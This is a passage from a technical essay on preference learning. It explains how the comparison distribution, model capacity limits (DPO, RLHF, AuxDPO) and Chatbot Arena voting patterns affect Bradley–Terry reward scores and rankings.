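Many datasets, including Llama 3's, don't draw the two responses independently from one distribution. Let ν(z|y) be the share of y's comparisons that are against z. The condition for the fit becomes

Σ_z ν(z|y) P(y beats z) = Σ_z ν(z|y) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The model still predicts each response's average win rate correctly, but the average is now over that response's own opponents. The predicted win rate is therefore a different function of the score for each y. A higher win rate no longer implies a higher score, because the response may have faced weaker opponents.

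With three responses, some μ always reproduces the pair frequencies, so this can't go badly wrong. But a response's weight in μ can differ from how often it appears. In the 5% case from the previous section, C makes up 47.5% of the responses that judges see but 83% of the matching μ. Independent draws from that μ would mostly pair C with itself, and judges never see those pairs.

A real failure takes at least four responses. Let J beat each of K, L and M 60% of the time, let M lose to each of the others 60% of the time, and let L beat K 90% of the time. J is the majority winner and M the majority loser, so J scores above M under any independent sampling. Now suppose judges compare only J with K, K with L, and L with M. The model can fit all three of these pairs exactly:

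- J is 0.41 above K.
- L is 2.20 above K.
- M is 0.41 below L.

M therefore scores 1.39 above J, so the model gives M an 80% chance of beating J, although J actually beats M 60% of the time. J won 60% of its comparisons and M won 40%, but J was compared only with the weak K and M only with the strong L. The model corrects for this difference in opponent strength using the one-score rule, which is false here.

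Comparing every pair doesn't restore the guarantee that a majority winner scores above a majority loser. If the three pairs that judges never saw instead receive 10% of the comparisons, split equally, and the other three share the remaining 90% equally, M still leads J by about 0.24 with unlimited votes.

Gölz and colleagues build a longer chain of this kind for three equally large groups of users, starting from a response that all three like equally. Each new response removes all utility for the group that liked the previous one most and gives each of the other two groups a smaller gain. The new response beats its predecessor slightly more than half the time, while average utility falls. If judges mostly compare neighboring responses, the scores rise along the chain. With a long enough chain and a weak enough penalty, RLHF selects a response that gives the average user almost no utility.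 The paper calls this loss, expressed as a ratio, distortion. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the link with the Borda count to pairs drawn jointly.

They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between language models. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so models can face different mixes of opponents.

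Any two responses that are compared against the same mix of opponents still rank by their win rate against that mix, because the right-hand side is then the same function for both. For example, suppose every pair has one response from model 1 and one from model 2, drawn independently, and the two models never produce the same text. Then each model's responses rank among themselves by how often they beat the other model's responses, but the ranking across the two models has no simple interpretation.

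### Is the dependence a defect?

One could fairly reply that any rating is relative to something. A chess rating depends on the pool of players, and people still use it. Munos and colleagues similarly describe a reward model as implicitly comparing one response with the distribution the model was trained on. On this view, the win rate against the sample is a good summary as long as the sample is named.

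Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when each judge has a fixed utility for every response, a response's Borda count is its percentile among the available responses, averaged over judges. The same holds for any μ, with percentiles taken among draws from μ. Each judge gets equal weight, however extreme their utilities are.

The percentile doesn't reflect how strong each preference is. Their example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, while the minority who need the grants benefit greatly from hearing about them. Including the information gives higher average utility, but leaving it out gets a higher Borda count. The problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry, since by their Theorem 3.4 no deterministic method can always recover the order of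 average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also point out that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

When a reward model is fitted this way, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in a Borda election. Under uniform sampling, if one of the five annotators with the ranking A > B > C falsely reports preferring C to B, B's win rate over C drops from 0.9 to 0.8, and A moves from a tie with B to first place.

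The theorem concerns the order of single responses, but reinforcement learning maximizes the policy's average score, which is different from its average win rate. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly and three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose a constraint forces the policy to produce the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing only those two responses then gives a higher average score than always giving the third (0.73 against 0.69), but the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

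Still, I think the reply mostly succeeds for independent draws, provided that μ is a useful baseline to beat. Suppose the current model nearly always produces C. Nine in ten annotators prefer B to C and only seven in ten prefer A to C, so B is the better replacement for what users get now, and the scores correctly rank it first. But for a developer choosing between A and B, A is the better choice, because six in ten annotators prefer it to B. The scores alone don't show which of these comparisons they reflect.

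Reporting μ alongside them would supply it. If the pairs are drawn jointly, there may be no single μ to report, and a team would have to publish how often it compared each kind of response with each of the others.

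## When a true reward exists but the trained model cannot express it

The link between scores and win rates can fail when the model cannot express the true reward, because training can't set each response's score freely. Which pairs are compared, and how often, can then affect the learned scores even though people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The best-studied example is DPO, in which the language model also serves as the reward model.

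### DPO's implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the ideal policy in the last step of RLHF, π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry probability that y beats z is

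σ( β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) ).

DPO adjusts the language model's own parameters to make the recorded votes as probable as possible under this formula. The implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is positive for responses the trained model produces more often than the reference policy does, and negative for those it produces less often.

If a policy could assign any probabilities to responses, this shortcut would do no harm, because every reward would correspond to some policy. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so most rewards correspond to no setting of its parameters. Gopalan and colleagues prove (their Proposition 1) that DPO with unlimited votes then finds a projection target in the same sense as before, but searches only the rewards that the policy can express.

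### A policy with one parameter

Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best and response 3 is the worst. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces all three equally often. The implicit rewards are (α, −α, 0) up to a constant, where α = βθ.

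Response 3's score therefore always lies exactly midway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest. Votes between 1 and 3 favor a positive α, since 1 really is better than 3, but a positive α also puts 2 below 3 by the same amount. Votes on the two pairs that include response 2 favor a negative α. With n12, n13 and n23 comparisons of the three pairs, the best compromise solves

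2·n12 (σ(2α) − 0.269) + n13 (σ(α) − 0.731) + n23 (σ(α) − 0.119) = 0,

where the three decimals are the true probabilities that 1 beats 2, that 1 beats 3 and that 3 beats 2. The table gives the solution for several sets of counts, and the resulting policy when β = 1. The reference policy's average reward is 2.

| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | α | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average true reward |
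|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2–3 | −2 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 2.75 |
| Only 1–2 | −0.50 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 |
| Equal | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | +0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 1.90 |
| Only 1–3 | +1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 |

The policy favors response 1 over response 2 once n13 exceeds 2·n12 + 1.65·n23. In the last two rows, training also lowers the average reward below its starting value. A smaller β strengthens the preference for the wrong response. With β = 0.1, n12 = n23 = 5 and n13 = 50, the policy produces response 1 about 98% of the time.

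The calculation assumes unlimited votes, and judges compare every pair in the third and fourth rows, so neither noise nor missing coverage explains these results. The model can also fail to rank responses by their win rate against the sample. With equal counts, response 1 scores below response 3, although response 1 wins 50% of the time against a uniform sample and response 3 wins only 30%.

Equal counts don't always prevent a drop in average reward either. Suppose the reference policy instead has θ = 2, so that it produces response 1 with probability 0.87 and response 2 with probability only 0.02. With equal counts and β = 1, α is still −0.43, which lowers θ to 1.57. Most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3, and the average reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87.

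### How RLHF avoids the problem near the reference policy

Suppose instead that a separate reward model has learned the rewards 2, 3 and 1 exactly, and only the policy trained on it is restricted to the one-parameter family. If β is large, the policy stays close to θ = 0, where a small increase in θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3's probability unchanged. The average reward changes by −θ/3 and the penalty is βθ²/3, so the best choice is θ = −1/(2β), or α = −0.5. This favors response 2 no matter how the comparisons were distributed.

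Response 3's reward no longer appears in the calculation, so any reward with the same gap between responses 1 and 2 would give the same policy. Gopalan and colleagues show more generally that, for large β, RLHF gives the same policy for two different rewards if their difference is uncorrelated, under the reference policy, with every change in log-probabilities that a small parameter change can make.

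Gopalan and colleagues describe the rewards that a policy can express as a curved surface within the space of all rewards, with the true reward lying off the surface. DPO projects the true reward onto the surface at a point that depends on the comparison counts. RLHF with an accurate reward model also gives a point on the surface. Near the reference policy, this is the point closest to the true reward in squared distance, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy, so it does not depend on the counts.

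### AuxDPO

Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary number δ(y) to each response's implicit reward during training, so the loss uses

σ( r_θ(y) − r_θ(z) + δ(y) − δ(z) ),

where r_θ is the implicit reward. The δ values must satisfy the same condition of being uncorrelated with any change the policy can make. In the example, this forces δ to be equal for responses 1 and 2 but leaves response 3's value free. Setting α to −0.5 and response 3's δ to −1.5 gives scores of −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which match the true rewards up to a constant. Every pair now fits, so the counts no longer matter. In the team's simulation, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 both with equal counts and with counts of 5, 5 and 50, while DPO went from −0.43 to 0.40.

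The team also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the benchmarks RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. RewardBench 2 contains preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro contains ten-option exam questions, which the team converted into pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The team trained in-domain models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. It trained out-of-domain models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The team measured how often each model rated the preferred response above the rejected one, and reported the percentage change from the model before training.

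AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench 2, AuxDPO gained 67% in-domain and 32% out-of-domain, compared with 56% and 14% for DPO. For the smallest model, out-of-domain training with DPO reduced accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. The 8-billion-parameter model also answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself after training on UltraFeedback. It got 39% right with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, compared with 25% before training.

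These are sizable improvements, but they don't establish that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. The team varied the comparison counts only in the three-response simulation. Also, in models this large, probably only δ = 0 meets the δ condition exactly on the training data. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs and even the smallest model has 600 million parameters, so the gradients for distinct training responses are probably linearly independent. The implementation replaces the exact condition with a penalty on each batch and adds a term to keep δ from vanishing. The gains could come partly from these extra terms acting as a regularizer.

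Judging by the same parameter count, a large model can probably match almost any scores on its training responses. If so, a function-class gap means that the model cannot match the true reward across the far larger set of responses it could encounter.

### When the reward model has a gap too

The favorable result for RLHF assumes a large β. In the example, exact RLHF with the true rewards gives α = −0.53 when β is 10, about −1.0 when β is 1, and close to −2 when β is very small. AuxDPO's −0.5 matches exact RLHF only in the large-β limit, where training barely changes the model.

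*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives an identity that explains this drift. The penalized RLHF objective has the same gradient with respect to the policy's parameters as the squared difference between true and implicit reward gaps on pairs drawn from the current policy. So RLHF is also a projection, but the current policy determines its weights. As β shrinks, the policy nearly stops producing response 1, and the fit then depends almost entirely on the gap between responses 2 and 3, which is 2.

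The analysis also gives RLHF the advantage of a perfect reward model. If the reward model could only express scores of the form (α, −α, 0), counts of 5, 5 and 50 would give α = 0.40, and RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods for each combination of restrictions, assuming unlimited data, perfect optimization and votes that follow Bradley–Terry. They judge each final policy by its true average reward minus the penalty.

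| What the trained models can express | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the ideal policy | Neither; both reach the ideal policy |
| The true reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| The ideal policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither | Either can win, but they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

To show that RLHF can be strictly better, they use essentially the same one-parameter policy, with two equally good responses and a worse third one, say with rewards 1, 1 and 0. When every pair is compared equally often, the evidence that response 1 beats response 3 cancels the evidence that response 2 beats response 3, so DPO leaves the policy uniform. RLHF with the true reward and a small β settles on one of the good responses and almost never produces the bad one. They then leave the policy unrestricted and limit the reward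 model to scores of the form (α, −α, 0). The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF changes nothing, while DPO finds the ideal policy.

Lopsided counts would help the restricted policy in this example. If judges compare responses 1 and 3 ten times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO gives α = 0.58. With β = 0.1, the policy produces response 1 more than 99% of the time, and the average reward rises from 0.67 to nearly 1. In the earlier example, the same proportions made DPO favor the wrong response. So no single set of counts is safe for every true reward, and a developer would already need to know the reward to choose the right counts.

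Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which samples fresh pairs during training. It can beat both standard methods when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations. But when the true reward is available and only the policy is restricted, online DPO can never beat RLHF. In their example, even a sampler designed for the purpose leaves the policy uniform.

### How large the gap is in real networks

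There is reason to expect a larger gap for a policy than for a reward model of the same size. A reward model gives a finished response one number. A policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probabilities must reflect the rewards of all the ways the response might continue. Shi and colleagues show that the ideal policy's target combines the reward with the reference model's predictions in this way, even if the reward is simple. But developers sometimes use reward models much smaller than their policies. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

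Their experiments agree with the theory but use restrictions far more severe than a developer would choose. The team trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety-related prompts and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and the true reward, and worse with the fully trained policy and the weak reward model. RLHF also did worse when both models were weak, which the team attributes to the reward model being more limited than the policy.

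More realistic evidence comes from comparing DPO's implicit reward with a standard reward model built on the same network. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward was consistently less accurate in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The standard reward models generally did better on new responses from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated ones, but the implicit rewards did about as well or better on math and code.

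Razin and colleagues trace this difference to what the models learn from the same data, so it needn't mean that implicit reward models cannot express the right reward. Training an implicit reward model raises or lowers the probabilities of particular tokens, so a higher reward for one response may not carry over to a paraphrase. A standard reward model computes its reward from the network's internal representation of the text, which can be similar for two differently worded responses.

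They also tested whether an implicit reward model must be able to generate good responses to recognize them. The task was to tell whether a sequence of points is a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a graph that visits every point exactly once. The implicit model and a standard reward model both classified every training pair correctly. On new pairs, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the standard model 98.0%, although the implicit model never generated a correct cycle. So at least on this task, restricting the reward to a ratio of probabilities didn't prevent an accurate fit.

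With limited data, the two methods can also differ when both models can express the true reward, because the reward model can need fewer comparisons to learn it. In a two-token example by Shi and colleagues, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted with a method suited to sparse rewards can achieve a squared error of roughly k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n for large n. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only under certain conditions. It proposes constraints to enforce the observed preferences, but notes that its method still needs tests on larger models.

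None of these experiments measures how far a large reward model's best achievable scores lie from the true ones. An experiment could test this by simulating unlimited votes from a known reward, training networks of increasing size under several comparison distributions, and measuring how quickly their scores converge. Any disagreement that persisted with ample data and thorough training would be due to the function-class gap. With human votes, the same test would also pick up departures from the one-score rule.

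## How far real comparisons depart from one score per item

In the running example, the one-score rule overstates A's win rate against C by 23 percentage points. Its errors on real votes are much smaller, at least on Chatbot Arena, where researchers have measured them best. Arena users vote between anonymous answers from two language models, and each vote counts as a comparison between the models, so each model gets a score rather than each response. The votes clearly violate the rule, but mostly by small amounts. Between closely related models, the violations go in a consistent direction.

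### Votes between related models

Choice theorists have long expected violations of this kind. In an example by the economist Gérard Debreu (1960), a listener chooses among recordings, two of which are of the same piece. The listener compares those two on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. A choice between either of them and a different piece depends more on taste.

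Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, which users cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they labeled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, models of one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds that i beats j = k_ij (s_i − s_j),

where s_i is model i's score and k_ij is the pair's decisiveness, or how steeply the odds rise with the score gap. Unrelated pairs have k = 1, and each kind of related pair has its own k, which the team estimated together with the scores. Plain Bradley–Terry sets k to 1 for every pair. If k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. With a free k for every pair, the votes couldn't separate the multipliers from the scores, so the test depends on having fixed the labels in advance.

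| Relation | Pairs in the older votes | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k, 2025 votes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Models of one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

The 2025 data cover 53 newer models but have only a thirteenth as many votes. The multipliers differ from 1 in the same direction and are jointly distinguishable from 1, but their individual intervals reach or nearly reach 1.

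For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 untied votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The team made the same comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times those implied by shared opponents, very close to the ratio of 1 that Bradley–Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes, and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

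Arena's heavy sampling of new models does not appear to explain the difference between siblings and unrelated models. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99, and dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. The treatment of ties matters more. The table leaves out ties, which made up 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

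### Similar wording, shared noise and pooled prompts

Related models also word their answers similarly. In the 2025 votes, decisiveness rose by 12% for each standard deviation increase in wording similarity, and family labels added almost nothing to the fit once wording similarity was included. In the 2024 votes that came with answer texts, the labels still improved the fit. In both datasets, similarity in meaning predicted decisiveness less well than similarity in wording.

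One possible explanation is shared noise. Suppose a voter's impression of each answer is its quality plus a random error, and the errors for two siblings have correlation ρ. The shared part cancels when the voter compares them, so the same difference in quality produces more lopsided votes. If errors for unrelated models are independent, k is approximately 1/√(1 − ρ), and a k of 1.37 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.47.

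Pooling votes over prompts could produce the same pattern even if the votes on each prompt obeyed Bradley–Terry. If a new version of a model scores 1 point above the old one on every prompt, it wins 73% of the votes. Suppose two unrelated models have the same average gap, but the gap is 3 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The better model then wins 95% of votes on the first half and 27% on the second. That is 61% overall, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45 under Bradley–Terry. Sibling models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so pooling lowers the better sibling's win rate less.

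This second cause would disappear in a reward model, which scores each response given its prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. It is a plausible one, since two samples from one model are close relatives and differences among annotators can have the same effect within a prompt. But their own further tests leave it open:

- Giving each model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics did not remove the multipliers. The topics are broad, though, and prompts still vary within them.
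- Four language-model judges chose among three answers, so the team could see whether a near-copy took votes mainly from its twin. It did when the team pooled choices over prompts, with a shift of 0.10 in log-odds. Within prompts the average shift was 0.03, with an interval that included zero.
- In MultiPref, a dataset that pairs six models' responses by design, human votes gave a k of 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for same-lab models. Both intervals included 1.

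The closest test on reward-model data uses the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released. Across 177,467 comparisons, pairs of samples from one model had a k of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), relative to pairs of one human and one model summary. But k was only 1.02 in the training data alone and 1.08 in the validation data alone. Decisiveness also fell as two models' summaries became more alike in meaning, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The team calls this result inconclusive.

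### The overall misfit in Arena votes

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) ran a broader test that covered pairs of every kind. Xing took 15,001 untied Arena votes on 74 well-sampled pairs among 32 models and split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. Sampling noise creates some cyclic part even when Bradley–Terry holds, so Xing also simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best Bradley–Terry fit. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds in the real votes and an average of 2.5% in the simulations (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence (p = 0.06).

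The departure from one score per item is statistically clear but reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote relative to the observed win rates, or roughly 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. The running example with equal weights loses about 0.041 bits, about 30 times the corrected figure. For win rates near one half, the loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) is about an eighth of the squared error in log-odds. A loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in log-odds, or 2 percentage points in a win rate.

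Models with many more parameters barely improve on this. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lets the chatbots' random errors be correlated, which can represent decisive pairs. Bakshi and colleagues tested this and other flexible models on held-out votes and found that they reduced the average loss by at most 0.02%. Their own correction, with four to six parameters, did better, but most of its gain came from predicting ties.

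Xing suggests that voters examine some pairs less carefully than others, but acknowledges that pooling over prompts and users could also produce the cyclic part. Limited attention would make hard-to-distinguish pairs look less decisive, whereas Bakshi and colleagues found comparisons between near-copies more decisive. Even a large violation of one score per item need not affect which item ranks first. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines Arena data in which GPT-4 beats every other selected model by a majority, although the full set of win rates fits no consistent order.

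### Cycles and disagreement in preference labels

Many studies of AI judges count cycles in a single judge's choices. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers preferences between long-form answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Such rates are weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because noisy choices that follow the model also produce cycles. If three answers have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a judge chooses once per pair according to Bradley–Terry, the choices form a cycle 12.7% of the time. If the three scores are equal, the rate is 25%.

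In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's judgments became less transitive as the compared models got closer in performance. Noise could also explain part of this pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less transitive throughout, which the paper attributes to that judge's inability to tell the answers apart.

Asking the same question many times separates random variation from systematic preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging which joke is funnier or which isotope has the longer half-life. They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X's win rate against Z is at least the larger of those two win rates. Any model that computes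 win rates as a single increasing function of score gaps has this property, so replacing σ with another increasing function can't fix a failure. The running example falls short by 0.2, since A should beat C at least 90% of the time but does so only 70% of the time.

In every task, the language models' choices departed from a single ranking by more than noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and option order were fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking. But in eight of the 28 model-task combinations, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking, so mixing can't fully explain the departures.

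Disagreement between annotators is easier to find than violations of the one-score rule, but disagreement doesn't imply that the rule is violated. Any two of the AI annotators in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

But stable disagreement between groups can break the rule, as an example in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows. If 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse, the earlier model wins 60% of the votes in every pair. One score per model would require a to beat c 69% of the time. The fitted order is still the same under any independent sampling, because each model does at least as well against every opponent as the models after it. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a population with quite different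 rankings but exactly the same pairwise win rates, so we can't tell from pairwise votes alone what kind of disagreement caused a violation.

Annotators can also be inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These are ratings of single items, so they don't test the one-score rule, but they suggest that changing the annotators can alter the true win rates, which no reweighting of pairs would reveal.

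The choice of annotators can affect decisiveness too. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The log-odds of a correct choice rose six times as fast with the size of the difference for the most discriminating participant as for the least. If a team sent some kinds of pairs to more discriminating annotators, those pairs would have a higher k for that reason alone.

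### Uneven sampling and removed models

A small misfit can move scores further when some pairs are much more common than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, using two million Arena votes. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of sampled comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing, without notice.

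They simulated the effect of removing models while users' prompts change. Four models, A to D, competed on two kinds of task, and their relative strengths depended on the task. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. The first thousand comparisons came mostly from one task and the next thousand mostly from the other. Compared with keeping all four models, removing D halfway through moved A and D down the final ranking and B and C up. D's record then reflected mainly the earlier task, and its opponents' scores still depended on that record. This shows that removal can reorder models, but the team chose the win rates, so the simulation doesn't measure how much removal has changed Arena's ranking.

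In another simulation, seven models had fixed true ratings and played 2,000 games. The fitted ranking was correct when any two models could meet, but misplaced four models when only a few pairings were allowed. The simulated outcomes followed Bradley–Terry exactly, so the errors came from noise or missing links between models, not from misspecification.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. The team promised to mark retired models clearly and did not dispute the removal simulations. Reweighting votes, as Arena's published method does, can offset unequal sampling but can't supply comparisons that never took place.

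The sharpest dispute was over private testing, where a developer tries several variants and publishes only the best. This inflates scores by selecting lucky results, whichever opponents the variants faced. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, which one passage gives as about 100 Elo points for 10 variants and another as 50 points for 20. On Arena's Elo scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the larger estimate depends on an arbitrary spread of scores and mixes luck with real differences between variants.

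### How far scores and ranks can move

Pair-dependent decisiveness makes the mix of similar and dissimilar pairs matter. Suppose siblings A and B have a true score gap of g, and judges compare them with each other and with an unrelated item C. Votes between A and B imply a gap of kg, while votes against C imply g. Maximum likelihood settles somewhere between the two. Xing shows that when all log-odds are small, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to them. For three items this gives

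r_A − r_B ≈ v ℓ_AB + (1 − v)(ℓ_AC − ℓ_BC), with v = w_AB/(w_AB + h) and h = w_AC w_BC/(w_AC + w_BC),

where ℓ_AB is the log-odds that A beats B and w_AB is that pair's share of the comparisons. For the two Llama models, treating their shared opponents as C, the fitted gap could be anywhere from 0.42, when direct votes are rare, to 0.61, when they dominate. That is a range of 33 Elo points, though Llama 3 70B stays ahead throughout. On Arena, about 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so the scores mostly reflect indirect evidence. As a result, plain scores leave the log-odds between relatives about 9% too close to zero on held-out votes.

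An unrelated model can swap ranks with one of the siblings only if the two are nearly tied. Suppose A leads its older version B by 0.5, a typical gap between related models, with k = 1.37, and C is slightly better than A. A's lopsided wins over B raise A's score. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, A overtakes C when C wins less than about 51.5% of their direct votes. If judges almost never compare A with C, the threshold rises to 54.6%.

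Larger reversals need much greater differences in decisiveness. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the better item in each pair wins a majority of the votes. Bradley–Terry still ranks B above A when all pairs are sampled equally, but only because votes between B and C are ten times as decisive as votes between A and C.

The leaderboard is correspondingly stable. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2023–24 scores for family relations, scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by at most 8. Ranks changed by at most three places, and no two models in the same family changed order. In the 2025 data, a correction based on answer similarity moved some models by up to 21 points. For comparison, when Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points.

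Shifts that hardly affect a leaderboard could matter more in RLHF, because the policy depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If two responses to one prompt showed the same discrepancy as the two Llama models, the choice of pairs could move their reward gap by up to 0.19. With β at 0.1, that would change their relative probability under the ideal policy by a factor of about 6.5. The typical Arena error of 0.085 would change it by a factor of 2.3.

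## On-policy pairs, off-policy pairs and sampling temperature

Developers rarely set the frequency of each pair directly. They choose which models write the responses and how randomly to sample from them, and these choices determine the comparison distribution. Most research papers take both responses from the model being trained, as Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues note in *PILAF* (2025). There is a good reason to do this even when Bradley–Terry is false, but it applies only to small changes to the policy.

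### What each design shows the judges

Let π be the current model and ρ another source, such as the reference policy or an older checkpoint. For two different responses y and z, the frequency of the pair is proportional to

- 2π(y)π(z) if both responses come from π,
- 2ρ(y)ρ(z) if both come from ρ,
- π(y)ρ(z) + ρ(y)π(z) if one comes from each.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyzes the last design, with the reference policy as ρ.

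A team can mix the two sources in two ways. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, draw each response from π with probability λ and from ρ otherwise, so some pairs have one response from each. A team can instead pool a dataset of pairs drawn entirely from π with one of pairs drawn entirely from ρ.

Suppose the current model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, while an older model mostly produced C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With the win rates of the running example and unlimited votes, the designs give these fits:

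| Source of the pairs | Share of A–B | Share of B–C and of A–C, each | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the current model | 69% | 15% | +0.29 |
| Both from the older model | 6% | 47% | −0.81 |
| One from each | 11% | 45% | −0.55 |
| Each response from either model at random | 23% | 38% | −0.17 |
| Half the pairs from each model | 46% | 27% | +0.14 |

Each model supplies half the responses in both of the last two rows, but the order of A and B reverses from one row to the other. The rows differ only in whether responses from one model are ever compared with responses from the other. Readers can't tell which of these designs a team used from a dataset card that lists "50% on-policy".

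When each pair contains one response from the old model and one from the new, responses that training has made more common are compared mostly with the old model's responses, and those it has made rarer are compared mostly with the new model's. As with other jointly drawn pairs, the scores need not follow any single win rate.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists earlier checkpoints, deliberately adversarial generators and human writers as off-policy sources of the losing response. It warns that if the losing responses are all obviously bad, a model trained on the data may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but not subtle ones about truthfulness.

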